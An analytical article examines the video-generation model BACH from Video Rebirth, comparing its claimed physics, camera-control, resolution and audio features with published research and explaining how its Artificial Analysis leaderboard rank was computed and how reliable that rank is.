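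Such a model describes only the surface of the face, though, and has to estimate whatever the photographs don't show. A single frontal picture, for example, contains little information about the profile. Tears, hair and skin texture need separate treatment. The formula also doesn't include forces, so the word "physics" fits it only loosely. Video Rebirth has not disclosed whether BACH uses recognition features, a face model or something else.

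### Building motion and physics into the model

*PhysFlow* (2026) puts physical information directly into attention. One network generates optical flow, a map of how each point in the picture moves from frame to frame, and a second network then generates video that follows this map. An attention module in the flow network uses the object's motion to shape the overall movement and its material to shape local deformation. The training set, made with a physics engine, contains more than 10,000 objects and 50,000 videos.

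*PhysCtrl* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate the paths of points in three-dimensional space from physical parameters and applied forces. An attention block in the model imitates interactions between particles. The researchers trained it on 550,000 simulated animations of objects made of four types of material, namely elastic, sand, plasticine and rigid. There are no separate categories for skin, muscle and cloth, which matter most in a film about people. Tang and colleagues describe this as a general limit of methods based on explicit physics, which usually need new simulators or training data for each new kind of event.

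**Rewards from a physics judge.** Developers can also leave the architecture alone and change what the model learns. Wang, Wang and Li built an automatic judge for this purpose. One part of it measures how similar each frame is to the next, using the features of an image-recognition model. For the other part, a language model writes an easy and a harder question about the mechanics of the scene, and a small video model checks both against the video. A video that fails the easy question gets 0, one that passes only the easy question gets 0.5, and one that passes both gets 1. The judge combines the two parts as

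s = w · s_subject + (1 − w) · s_mechanics

where training sets the weight w. The researchers fitted the judge to human ratings of videos made from 300 prompts, with ten videos for each.

They then had a video generator produce four videos for each of 108 prompts. The judge's favourite and least favourite formed a pair, and further training made the generator more likely to produce videos like the favourite. The method, called direct preference optimization, normally treats all pairs alike, but the researchers gave more weight to pairs with unusual scores. They applied the procedure to two generators and tested them on VBench2, a benchmark that scores several relevant properties separately:

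| Score out of 100 | VideoCrafter2, before and after | Wan2.1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Human identity | 87.8 → 87.6 | 85.1 → 86.1 |
| Mechanics | 65.6 → 67.1 | 60.9 → 62.6 |
| Motion rationality | 17.2 → 22.4 | 21.4 → 24.5 |

After training, VideoCrafter2's motion became more sensible but its score for human identity fell slightly, so improving one property does not guarantee improving another. Most of the gains were small, and both models still scored below 25 for motion rationality.

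The judge would also need changes before it could help with a film like BACH's. It compares only neighbouring frames, so it can miss slow drift. If a frame's features turned by 2 degrees at every step, neighbouring frames would have a cosine similarity of 0.9994, but after 45 steps the similarity to the original frame would be 0. A cut also lowers the score, even if the actor's face stays the same, because it changes the whole picture.

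In *Physics-Guided Motion Loss for Video Generation Model*, Xue, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) add a training loss that penalizes motion that stretches or jerks. They detect this motion in the frequencies of the video. If vertical stripes that repeat every 20 pixels move sideways at 4 pixels per frame, the brightness at a fixed point completes a cycle every 5 frames. If the stripes repeat every 40 pixels, a cycle takes 10 frames. The frequency in time is always the speed multiplied by the frequency in space.

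Any picture is a sum of such stripe patterns, in many widths and directions. When an object moves as a whole at constant velocity, all its patterns share that velocity and satisfy one equation:

ωₜ + vₓωₓ + v_yω_y = 0

Here ωₓ and ω_y are the frequencies in space, ωₜ is the frequency in time, and vₓ and v_y are the components of the velocity. If an object stretches like rubber, its parts move at different speeds and no single velocity fits them all. The training program finds the best-fitting velocity for a window of 16 frames, and the penalty grows with the remaining mismatch. Similar penalties cover rotation and changes in size, and the program gives most weight to whichever type of motion the clip already fits best.

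Xue and colleagues tested the method on four video models. It reduced Open-Sora's warping error, the mismatch that remains after shifting one frame to line up with the next, by 37 percent. Wan2.1's average on PhyGenBench, a benchmark for physical plausibility, rose from 0.548 to 0.602 out of 1. The researchers also showed 106 people pairs of videos made with and without the added penalty. Viewers chose the video made with the penalty 74 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. They were asked which video looked better overall, including sharpness and colour, so the result does not measure motion alone.

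This method is aimed more at plausible motion than at physical law. The correctly falling cup speeds up, so it does not fit a single velocity and is penalized somewhat, while the cup that glides down at constant speed fits the equation perfectly. Xue and colleagues also note that they do not model jointed movement, elastic deformation, fluids or complex contact between objects. A person walking involves the first of these, and a face crying involves the second. In a sample of 1,000 training clips, simple movement, rotation and scaling of the whole picture described 60.5 percent well.

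### Choosing among unfinished videos

Tang and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and try to pick the most physically plausible of its outputs. They trained a small checker on 343 CogVideoX-2B videos that people had labelled as physically plausible or not. The checker uses the generator's internal features while the video is still noisy, and it reached an AUC of 0.68 on videos held back from training.

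For each prompt, the program starts four videos from different random noise. After 20 of the 50 steps it keeps the two highest-scoring videos, and after 10 more it keeps one. This takes 20 × 4 + 10 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 120 video steps, compared with 200 for finishing all four. The time per prompt fell 37 percent, from 778 to 490 seconds.

On PhyGenBench, early selection scored 0.515, the same as finishing all four videos and then using the checker to pick one. Random selection scored 0.490. The checker raised scores in optics, heat and materials, but in mechanics, the category closest to movement, it lowered the score from 0.508 with random selection to 0.492.

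GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as the judge, rated the checker's choice above a single ordinary video in 50 percent of cases and below it in 25.6 percent. But it also rated randomly selected videos above the ordinary ones, by a wider margin of 55.6 to 18.8 percent. A random choice from four attempts should be no better on average than a single attempt, so something other than the checker must have contributed to both results. In a direct comparison, GPT-4o rated the checker's choice above the random one by 31.2 to 20.6 percent, and all or nearly all of the remaining cases were ties. The checker's benefit is probably real but modest.

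Video Rebirth would need labelled videos from BACH to use this checker on its own model. When Tang and colleagues trained classifiers on one generator's videos and tested them on another's, the average AUC fell from 0.637 to 0.538, close to chance.

### What Physics-Native Attention could be

Video Rebirth called PNA an "architecture" in November 2025 and a "mechanism" at launch. Taken literally, those words point to a change in the network's attention, perhaps with physical inputs as in PhysFlow and PhysCtrl. Designers could, for example, add a term bᵢⱼ to the comparison between two patches:

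wᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + bᵢⱼ)

They could make bᵢⱼ larger when a model of the body places both patches on the same arm or cheek. Tokens with information about a character's face would also act through attention, and would fit the launch release's emphasis on identity.

A physics judge or a motion loss fits the name less well, because both change how the model learns but not the form of its attention. A company could still call the result "physics-native" if the model had learned physical patterns in training. Selecting among unfinished videos fits worst, because it happens outside the generator's attention. The name doesn't rule out any of these techniques, and BACH could use several at once.

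Liu's recent research does not settle the question. A search for papers he and his team have published since late 2024 found only one with authors from Video Rebirth, *Through the PRISM*. In it, Wu and colleagues also select among unfinished videos, but by predicted human preference instead of physical accuracy.

This method would not necessarily improve the physics, because people may well prefer a beautiful clip in which a cup falls incorrectly. It also keeps the video generator frozen, so it cannot be a new form of attention inside the generator.

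Video Rebirth has published no equation for PNA, and searches found no test that isolates its effect. Developers usually isolate a component's effect with an ablation, in which they train two versions of a model on the same data, one with the component and one without, and compare the results. An ablation is especially important for PNA because the company's November release credited realism to PNA and curated data together, and better data alone could produce much of the improvement.

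Fuad Karmi's Arabic version of a Forbes article (June 2026) quotes Liu as calling the preview's sixth-place ranking a strong signal that the company's architectural approach works. But the ranking compares complete models, which also differ in data, size and training, and it involves no reference photographs.

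## How BACH is said to follow camera directions and produce picture and sound

Video Rebirth attributes BACH's ability to follow camera and lighting directions to its second named component, the Dual Diffusion Transformer (DDiT). In the launch release, the company claims physical accuracy for three example directions: a whip pan, a rack focus and a Rembrandt lighting setup. These are standard film-making terms for effects that a viewer can check on screen.

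### What the three directions should look like

In a whip pan, the camera stays in one place and turns sideways so fast that the picture smears. Suppose it swings 90 degrees in three tenths of a second, from the woman in the red coat to the blue door. If the lens takes in 60 degrees across 1,920 pixels and the shutter is open for a sixtieth of a second per frame, everything smears by about 160 pixels on average. The streaks should be shorter at the start and end, because a real camera needs time to speed up and slow down. Near and distant objects should slide across the picture together, because turning barely changes the camera's viewpoint. Liu contrasts the whip pan with a slow push, in which the camera moves forward and nearby objects grow faster than distant ones.

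A rack focus shifts the focus from one distance to another during a shot. *Video Depth-From-Defocus* (2016) uses the usual lens model, in which blur depends only on an object's distance and the focus distance, as long as the aperture and focal length stay fixed. The width of the blur on the sensor is

c = A · f · |D − F| / (D · (F − f))

where A is the diameter of the aperture, f the focal length, D the distance to the object and F the distance in focus. Take a 50-millimetre lens with a 25-millimetre aperture and a sensor 36 millimetres wide. The woman stands 2 metres away and the door is at 6 metres. With the focus on her, the door has a blur of about 23 pixels in a 1080p picture. As the focus passes 3 metres on its way to the door, both have a blur of about 11 pixels, and a lamp post at 3 metres is briefly sharp. A model that had only learned to fade blur from the background to the foreground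 could leave the lamp post soft throughout.

In Rembrandt lighting, the main light is placed high and to one side of the face. The shadow of the nose meets the shadow on the far cheek, leaving a small triangle of light under the eye. The light stays fixed, so the triangle should change shape or vanish when the woman turns her head. Video Rebirth attributes the triangle to "physically modelled interaction" rather than a filter, but has not explained how BACH models light.

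### How a model learns camera terms

Most models learn camera terms from captions. If enough training clips with horizontal streaks are captioned "whip pan", the network links the two, just as it links "red coat" to a certain look. This requires captions that name the camera work and enough clips that include it, but *Auteur* (2026) reports that ordinary video collections contain mostly centred, eye-level shots. A model that ignores camera directions can therefore look competent on such footage. Standard measures also do not show whether a model followed an instruction, so *Auteur* introduces a benchmark that tests each aspect of framing separately. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) also tests camera language as a separate category, covering movement, angle, shot size and transitions.

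Video models can learn information about the camera without receiving it as an input. *AC3D* (2025) found such information in one trained video transformer, from about the ninth block onward. The test covered only camera paths from RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos, so it doesn't establish that the model represents moves such as whip pans.

Words also leave details open, such as how far and how fast the camera should turn. Developers can supply the exact path instead. *CamPilot* (2026) uses a common format called the Plücker embedding, which describes the line of sight through every pixel with six numbers. Three give its direction d and three give its moment m = o × d, where o is the camera's position. If the origin is the camera's first position, a whip pan changes d while m stays at zero. A straight push leaves d unchanged but changes m for nearly every pixel, so the network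 receives very different inputs for the two movements.

*AKiRa* (2024) adds a similar map with an aperture and focus setting for each pixel. When the researchers shifted the focus point during a clip, the blurred area moved with it, as in a rack focus. A model can also learn lens behaviour from real photographs. In *Learning to Refocus with Video Diffusion Models* (2025), Tedla, Zhang and colleagues trained a video model on smartphone pictures of the same scenes at different focus distances. The model generates a short video that runs through those distances from a single blurred photograph.

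In the launch release, Video Rebirth describes directing BACH in words and does not mention drawing a camera path. A language model could still translate those words into a path internally.

Developers can also reward a model for accurate camera control after its main training. *Taming Camera-Controlled Video Generation with Verifiable Geometry Reward* (2025) estimates the camera path in a generated video, divides it into short segments and compares each with the matching segment of a reference path. Scoring each segment separately gives the model more precise feedback than one score for the whole clip. This training produced more accurate camera control than learning from examples alone.

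Rewards based on general human preference are riskier. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), training with a popular set of rewards cut a measure of movement from 54.17 to 2.78, even though one of the rewards was for motion quality. Adding a reward for general visual appeal raised the overall score but did not restore movement, so the researchers had to reward motion directly. A model with this fault would be poor at whip pans, even if its individual frames looked good.

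No published test measures how well BACH follows camera directions. *5 New Video AI Tools Dropping This Week*, a blog post from MindStudio, which sells access to AI models, describes an informal trial in which celebrity likenesses held up reasonably well from the front but began to break down in profile. That would be a problem for any shot that circles a face. A single attempt at a man in a blue suit jaywalking and running from the police "produced a mess", but one clip is very little evidence. The post does not report testing any of the three directions in the launch release.

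### What "dual" could mean

In its March funding release, Video Rebirth credited "Dual DiT" with "prompt adherence", and by May it was crediting DDiT with "precise directorial control". It has not explained which two things "dual" refers to, and several established designs would fit the name.

The two parts could be text and video. In ByteDance's 12-billion-parameter model *Waver* (2025), the first 16 layers process text and video with separate parameters and combine them only during attention. The other 40 layers use the same parameters for both. Separate parameters help the network match words to pictures, but they are wasteful because a prompt has far fewer tokens than a video. Shared parameters are more efficient but can slow down learning. The combination learned faster than either design alone. This reading best fits the emphasis on following prompts, although it would make DDiT a fairly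 ordinary design.

They could also be picture and sound. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) uses wording very close to Video Rebirth's, describing a "dual-branch Diffusion Transformer" that generates both together. But neither of Video Rebirth's 2026 releases links DDiT to sound.

Another possibility is that one part handles the overall composition and the other handles fine detail. *BACH 1.0*, a blog post from the AI vendor Ponpon, states without giving a source that one of DDiT's two streams focuses on "spatial fidelity".

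### A documented dual-stream model

*SkyReels-V4* is dual in two of these senses, because it has one branch for video and one for sound, and the early layers of each branch have separate parameters for text. Its published design is an analogy for how BACH might work, though nothing public connects the two systems. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the woman and asks for a five-second clip in which she opens the creaking door and says hello.

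1. A program rewrites the request as a structured caption, with labelled parts for speech, sound effects, music, singing and any text on screen.
2. A language model that can also interpret images and sound processes the caption and the photograph together. Both branches receive the result.
3. The encoder turns the photograph into latents and places them before the noisy video latents, at negative time positions. The network can thus tell the reference from the clip itself. The sound branch starts from its own random noise.
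4. Each branch applies attention to its own tokens together with the text. The video branch then draws on the text a second time, because its influence can fade in the later layers.
5. The branches exchange information in every block. The sound tokens first draw on the picture, and the video tokens then draw on the updated sound:

   a′ = a + CrossAttention(a, v)
   v′ = v + CrossAttention(v, a′)

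The creak can therefore follow the door's movement, and the woman's lips can follow her words.
6. Each branch estimates its velocity, and the program removes a little noise from both. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until picture and sound are clean.

A five-second clip has 21 time positions in the video branch but 218 in the sound branch, so the model multiplies the sound positions by 21/218, or about 0.096, to align the two. A creak halfway through the clip, at sound position 109, then falls at 10.5, halfway through the video positions.

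The developers started the video branch from an existing text-to-video model and trained the sound branch from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, mostly speech. They removed speech clips in which the voice and lips did not match closely enough. If BACH resembles this model, camera directions would enter through the caption and affect the picture in step 4.

### Native 1080p

Video Rebirth calls BACH's 1080p output "native", meaning that BACH generates video at that resolution instead of saving computation by enlarging a smaller video. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* still described enlargement as common practice in July 2026. The model it presents generates video at 480p and then enlarges it to 1080p.

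*Waver* generates videos at 720p, and a second network, the refiner, converts them to 1080p. To train the refiner, the team shrank 1080p videos to 360p, enlarged them again, added heavy noise to their latents and taught it to recover the originals. In the team's comparison, the two stages together took 40 percent less time than generating at 1080p directly.

The refiner enlarges the picture and also repairs faults from the first stage. With enough added noise, it turned a woman in one video into a man. A refiner can therefore generate much new detail, so the distinction between "native" and "upscaled" is less clear than the launch release implies.

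*UltraGen* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that enlarging a video mainly makes it sharper and adds too little real detail. Its model generates video at full resolution by splitting attention into two branches. The local branch divides each frame into a K-by-K grid of windows and compares only tokens in the same window, which cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of K². A 4-by-4 grid therefore needs one sixteenth as many comparisons. The windows shift from layer to layer to prevent seams at their edges.

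Local attention alone could put a different dog in every window when the prompt asks for one. The global branch therefore shrinks the latent, applies attention to the whole frame at that smaller size and enlarges the result. The model blends the two:

z = α(t) · z_global + (1 − α(t)) · z_local

The weight α depends on the noise level t, so the model can favour the overall layout early in generation and detail later. At the highest resolution the researchers timed, their model took 1 hour 50 minutes to generate 81 frames on four Nvidia H20 processors, compared with 8 hours 46 minutes for the version of Wan it builds on.

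Hu and colleagues show that native 1080p is possible without full attention, but 81 frames are less than a tenth of the 900 in a 30-second film at 30 frames a second. Video Rebirth has not specified whether its 1080p claim covers Montage films as well as single clips. A film's pixel count can't show whether it was generated at 1080p, because a video enlarged to 1080p has the same number of pixels.

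Higher resolution also doesn't guarantee that people will prefer a video. In August 2026, a 720p version of Seedance 2.0 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

### Native 30 frames per second

In its March release, Video Rebirth also claimed the "World's First Native 30fps". It did not define "native", which normally means that the model generates all 30 frames for each second of video, rather than generating fewer and having a second program interpolate the rest. The company gave no evidence that BACH was first, and its May launch release does not mention a frame rate.

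The difference is greatest in fast movement. At 15 frames a second, the whip pan described above turns the camera 20 degrees between frames, a third of the picture's width. An interpolation program has to match the streaks in one frame to those in the next, and mistakes can produce doubled or warped objects. The program can also miss an event that falls between two frames, such as the moment a bouncing ball touches the floor.

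Interpolation can still work well if the program doing it is a capable video model. *SkyReels-V4* trains its main model at 16 frames a second, and its refiner doubles the rate to 32 while increasing the resolution. The refiner uses the text and reference images as well as the neighbouring frames, so it can generate plausible movement instead of just blending two pictures. Generating 30 frames a second directly instead of 16 would require about 3.5 times as many comparisons under full attention.

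Accounts of BACH attribute its frame rate to a "Multi-Step Sampling Loss" (MSSL). Video Rebirth has not published a definition, equation or test of MSSL, and neither the March release nor the launch release mentions it. The name suggests a change in training, since a loss is the measure of error that developers try to reduce when training a network. Ordinary diffusion training checks the network's estimate at one noise level at a time. But during generation, each step starts from the result of the last, so small errors can build up. Training with a multi-step loss could run several steps in a row and penalize the error at the end.

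*Learning the integral of a diffusion model* (2026) describes related methods in which a network learns to predict the combined result of many small steps, which makes generation faster. If MSSL does something similar, it could reduce the computation needed to generate video at 30 frames a second. The frame rate itself depends on the training videos and the number of frames the model generates, not on MSSL.

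### Sound effects, voice and music

According to the launch release, BACH generates sound effects, voiceover and background music "alongside the visual output in the same workflow". This could mean joint generation, as in SkyReels-V4, where picture and sound influence each other at every step. It could equally mean that BACH finishes the picture first and then passes it to separate programs for sound effects, voice and music. In both cases, the user would press one button and receive one file. *BACH*, another post from Ponpon, changes the wording to "in the same pass", which implies joint generation and is a stronger claim than Video Rebirth made.

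The choice matters most when people speak on screen. If the sound is added last, the voice has to match the existing lip movements, or another program has to redraw the mouth. *SkyReels-V4* lists mismatched lips and speech among the common faults of pipelines that handle picture and sound separately. Voiceover is easier because the audience doesn't see the narrator, so an ordinary text-to-speech program could add it to a finished film. The launch release promises voiceover but does not mention spoken dialogue or lip synchronization.

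Sound effects need precise timing, but they don't have to be generated jointly with the picture either. When a user edits an existing video in SkyReels-V4, the sound branch creates a new soundtrack to match the partly fixed picture. Music can be timed more loosely, though a film with several shots usually benefits from music that fits the cuts.

Joint generation does not guarantee good synchronization. *Seedance 2.0* contains ByteDance's own comparison of six systems that generate sound with the picture, using clips made from a starting image:

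| System | Synchronization | Sound quality | Following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.54 | 3.61 | 3.70 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 2.95 | 3.07 | 3.10 |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.85 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.69 | 2.68 | 2.79 |
| Kling 2.6 | 2.27 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Wan 2.6 | 2.18 | 2.20 | 2.55 |

Some of the models had even more trouble with stereo sound, which should move with its source on screen. Kling 2.6 scored 2.07 for synchronizing it and Wan 2.6 scored 1.92. ByteDance considers both scores below usable quality. ByteDance has an interest in the outcome, but the wide range of scores suggests that training and data matter at least as much as generating sound and picture together.

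*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance moved from parallel picture and sound streams in its earlier work to a single system in Seedance 2.0. Synchronized sound therefore doesn't require two separate streams, and a "dual" architecture would not by itself give BACH an advantage. The comparison does not include BACH, and the ranking that Video Rebirth advertised at launch covers only silent clips.

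## What sixth place on Artificial Analysis measured

The sixth place that Video Rebirth advertised at launch comes from the Video Arena, where Artificial Analysis asks people to choose between two videos made from the same prompt. It is the best outside evidence of BACH's visual quality, because Artificial Analysis ran the comparison, not Video Rebirth. A copy of the launch release on ohsem.me (2026) calls the arena "the largest blind benchmark for AI video".

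### From a vote to a score

WaveSpeed's *Why HappyHorse top AI video leaderboard 2026*, a vendor's blog post from April 2026, a month before BACH's launch, describes the arena as a blind vote between two videos that different models made from the same prompt. If the prompt is "a woman in a red coat opens a blue door", a voter watches both models' versions and picks one without knowing which model made which. An advantage over scoring is that voters don't have to agree on what seven out of ten means. But a vote records only which video someone preferred, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

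Artificial Analysis then has to turn thousands of votes on different pairs into one number per model. According to PixVerse, it did this in May by fitting a Bradley-Terry model. This model assumes that each video generator i has a single strength βᵢ, and that the chance of a voter preferring i to j is

P(i over j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

A program looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times voters preferred i to j, it maximizes

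log L = Σ wᵢⱼ · log P(i over j)

with the sum running over all pairs. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each generator equals the number it actually had.

The fit can compare generators that voters never compared directly. If voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 60 of 100, the model predicts a 69 percent preference for A over C. If voters then compare A and C directly and prefer A in only 60 of 100, no set of strengths reproduces all three results. The best fit predicts 57 percent for A over B and for B over C, and 63 percent for A over C. A single score per model always involves some averaging of this kind, because people may like one generator for faces and another for landscapes.

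To get the published scores, Artificial Analysis converts the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The conversion multiplies each strength by about 174 and adds a constant. For two models with scores A and B, the expected share of votes for the first is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64 percent of the votes, 200 points to 76 percent and 400 points to 91 percent. Adding 500 to every score would not change these predictions, so a score of 1,227 is meaningful only in comparison with the other models' scores in the same table.

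Chess federations traditionally update Elo ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the organizer chooses K. With K = 32, a model rated 1,227 that beat one rated 1,355 would gain about 22 points. The final ratings depend on K and on the order of the games. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a University of Michigan study that found that rankings from such a system depend heavily on its settings. Bradley-Terry has no such settings, and the researchers thought it could be the best option for large datasets in which every model has a similar number of comparisons. The Video Arena only partly met that condition in May, when BACH had fewer than half as many samples as the leading model.

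Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trace the method to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. They studied its use in Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots that collected over two million votes on more than 150 models in its first year.

### The table of 9 May 2026

PixVerse's post includes the top six rows of the silent text-to-video table. The last column uses the Elo formula to estimate how often voters would prefer BACH in a direct comparison.

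| Rank | Model | Developer | Elo score | 95% interval | Samples | Expected votes for BACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HappyHorse-1.0 | Alibaba | 1,355 | ±10 | 8,343 | 32% |
| 2 | Seedance 2.0 (720p) | ByteDance | 1,272 | ±8 | 8,665 | 44% |
| 3 | Kling 3.0 (1080p) | Kuaishou | 1,250 | ±9 | 5,804 | 47% |
| 4 | Kling 3.0 Omni (1080p) | Kuaishou | 1,234 | ±9 | 5,226 | 49% |
| 5 | Grok Imagine | xAI | 1,233 | ±8 | 6,198 | 49% |
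| 6 | Bach-1.0 Preview | Video Rebirth | 1,227 | ±10 | 3,659 | – |

BACH would win about a third of its comparisons against HappyHorse and close to half against the two models ranked directly above it. Kuaishou made two of the five models that ranked higher, so Video Rebirth came fifth among developers.

PixVerse sells a competing product, but its figures closely match those Artificial Analysis published. A June copy of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* also lists the five leading silent models, all scoring within two points of their scores in PixVerse's copy of the May table. Kling 3.0 Omni had slipped from 1,234 to 1,232, which let Grok Imagine overtake it. The June list ends at fifth place, and searches found no page from Artificial Analysis that names BACH, so its exact score comes only from PixVerse's copy.

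On launch day, *BACH AI Debuts* (Flores, 2026) gave BACH 1,223 points and Kling 3.0 Omni 1,224. Both scores are lower than in PixVerse's table, so Flores probably used an earlier snapshot rather than mistyping BACH's score. That snapshot may have been more than two days older, because Kling 3.0 Omni gained ten points between the two sources, while none of the five leading models moved by more than two points between 9 May and the June copy. It could date from late April, since PixVerse's table gives April as the preview's release month.

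### How firm the rank was

The six-point gap between BACH and Grok Imagine is well within the margin of error. If the two scores have independent errors of ±10 and ±8, the difference has an error of √(10² + 8²), or about ±13, so voters might have slightly preferred either model. A six-point gap gives the lower-scored model an expected vote share of 49.1 percent. Telling that from an even split by direct comparison alone would take about 13,000 votes on that pair, while BACH had 3,659 samples across all its opponents.

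The 128-point gap to HappyHorse is far outside the margin of error of about ±14 points. The 23-point gap between BACH and Kling 3.0 is small but probably also real. PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* calculates that for another 23-point gap, between Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, voters would choose the higher-rated model only about 53 percent of the time. It advises treating models within 30 to 50 points of each other as essentially tied. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a tool, but it confuses the size of a preference with its certainty. With enough votes, a preference can be certain and still be too small to make much difference to anyone using the model.

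Artificial Analysis also publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model, and BACH's ran from 4 to 12. On the June copy of the with-audio board, these ranges match where the top and bottom of each model's interval would rank among the other models' scores. BACH's interval in May ran from 1,217 to 1,237. At 1,237 it would have passed Grok Imagine and Kling 3.0 Omni but not Kling 3.0, which gives fourth place, as published. If the lower limit follows the same rule, six more models scored between 1,217 and 1,227.

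In that case, the nine models from fourth to twelfth place were within about 17 points of one another, and voters would prefer the best of them to the worst only about 52 percent of the time. Vidu Q3 Pro was probably one of the nine, and Ponpon's post *BACH* calls its performance comparable to BACH's.

The true uncertainty was probably somewhat larger than ±10. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the intervals treat every vote as independent, so they may be slightly too narrow if votes by the same person, or on the same prompt, tend to go the same way. A later revision also added the uncertainty in every other model's score. On the image-to-video board with audio, an October 2026 copy of *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* gives Seedance 2.5 an interval of ±17 from 3,688 samples, almost the same number as BACH had. An interval that wide would still leave BACH behind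 the top three in May, but its place among the others would be even less certain.

### The case for the result

The score is impressive for a company founded about 18 months earlier. Alibaba, ByteDance, Kuaishou and xAI, all far larger companies, were the only developers ahead of it in the May table. No model from Google, OpenAI or Runway ranked above BACH. Nearly half of voters would be expected to choose BACH's video over one from Kling 3.0, a leading commercial model that had been on the market for three months.

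Blind voting also removes some of the usual reasons to distrust a launch announcement. Voters could not favour a famous brand or be swayed by technical terms. As long as Artificial Analysis controlled the prompts and the clips, Video Rebirth could not win votes by showing only its best films. Artificial Analysis states that it accepts no payment from providers for listings or favourable results.

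A generator that often produced melting hands or ignored half the prompt would lose many comparisons, whatever its strengths. The preview's high score is therefore good evidence that it could make attractive silent clips from text, at a level close to the best commercial systems of the time other than HappyHorse.

It is doubtful, however, that the Video Arena was the largest blind benchmark, as the launch release claimed. In September 2026, Arena's *Text to Video*, a separate public ranking, listed a ByteDance model with 52,864 votes and an OpenAI model with 50,415. None of the top six models in the May table from Artificial Analysis had more than 8,665 samples, although the dates differ.

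The two sites also disagreed about the best model in spring 2026. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Arena put Seedance 2.0 ahead of HappyHorse in text-to-video by 1,460 points to 1,444, though it marked both results as preliminary. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for video without sound, HappyHorse led by 83 points. At those scores, HappyHorse would be expected to win about 48 percent of votes against Seedance on Arena and 62 percent on Artificial Analysis. Different prompts, voters or treatment of sound could explain the gap. A rank of sixth "in the world" on Artificial Analysis therefore applies only to that site's prompts and voters.

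### What the voters did not judge

The silent board leaves out sound, which can change the order considerably. On the June boards, HappyHorse led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points without sound, but the two tied at 1,211 with it. Among Lightricks' models, LTX-2 Pro scored highest without sound and lowest with it, 72 points behind LTX-2.3 Fast. BACH is not among the 23 models on the June board with audio, or the 31 on the board for image-to-video with audio that Artificial Analysis published in August.

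The ranking did not use reference images either, and even the image-to-video boards would not properly test how the model handles them. Those boards use the picture as the first frame of the video, so the model starts from a finished composition. With Montage, the model has to put a person from one photograph into a place from another, often at an angle that neither shows.

The length of the clips that voters saw in May is unclear. In November 2026, the price and speed charts in Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* still used five-second clips at 720p, and the arena's current standard is ten seconds at 1080p. Both are much shorter than a 30-second film. As the results of Huang and colleagues suggest, a good score for attractive single clips gives little indication of how well Montage keeps a face the same over six or seven shots.

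Artificial Analysis tested only the preview, and Video Rebirth has not explained what changed before the public launch. The public version may be better, but companies can also reduce a model's quality to make it cheaper or faster for release. PixVerse's table lists the preview's API pricing as "Coming soon", so customers may not have been able to use the version that Artificial Analysis tested.

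Voters choose the video they like better, for any reason, and the total has no separate scores for physics, camera work or faces. BACH's 1,227 points therefore cannot confirm Video Rebirth's claims about Physics-Native Attention or the Dual Diffusion Transformer.

### Private testing on leaderboards

Leaderboards can also mislead when developers choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

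This raises a score even when the variants are equally good, because some will be luckier than others. If ten identical models each had BACH's margin of ±10, the highest of the ten scores would be about 8 points too high on average. The scores around BACH's in May were so close that 8 points could move a model up two places. If the variants differ in quality or suit different prompts, the developer can gain more.

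Searches found no evidence that Video Rebirth tested several variants or withheld any results. Artificial Analysis does evaluate some models before the public can use them, which helps keep the test blind. HappyHorse entered anonymously in April 2026 and reached first place before Alibaba claimed it, according to The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video*. The developer's name therefore could not have influenced voters or commentators.

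### The rules in December 2026

Artificial Analysis has since changed the ranking a good deal. The current version for silent text-to-video, v2.1, uses 500 prompts. Each model makes a ten-second widescreen video at 1080p and 24 frames a second, or the nearest settings it supports. Artificial Analysis never enlarges lower-resolution videos, and it shows those above 1080p at 1080p.

The prompts cover ten areas of use, such as advertising, live-action film and architecture, and a list of abilities. The company samples evenly across combinations of the two. Several of the abilities correspond closely to what Video Rebirth claims for BACH:

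- **Multi-Scene & Narrative** includes montage, transitions between shots and keeping a character's identity the same across them.
- **Camera Control** includes the whip pan and the rack focus, two of the three directions in BACH's launch release.
- **Lighting & Materials** includes shadows, exposure and colour temperature.
- **Physics** includes mechanics, optics, and cause and effect.

Each ability can have its own leaderboard once it has enough votes. If BACH ranked high on the first of these, that would be much more relevant to Montage than its overall rank in May, though the leaderboard would still cover only ten-second clips made from text.

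The voting has also become stricter. Both videos play at full size in one player, and the voter can switch between them. Voters see short hints about what the prompt is meant to test. They can't vote until each video has played for at least eight seconds, which gives them a chance to notice faults near the end. About one comparison in five is a hidden check with an answer that nearly everyone agrees on. If a voter fails these checks, Artificial Analysis discards every vote from that session.

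Only votes from screened private evaluators now count towards the benchmark scores, though the public can still vote in the arena.

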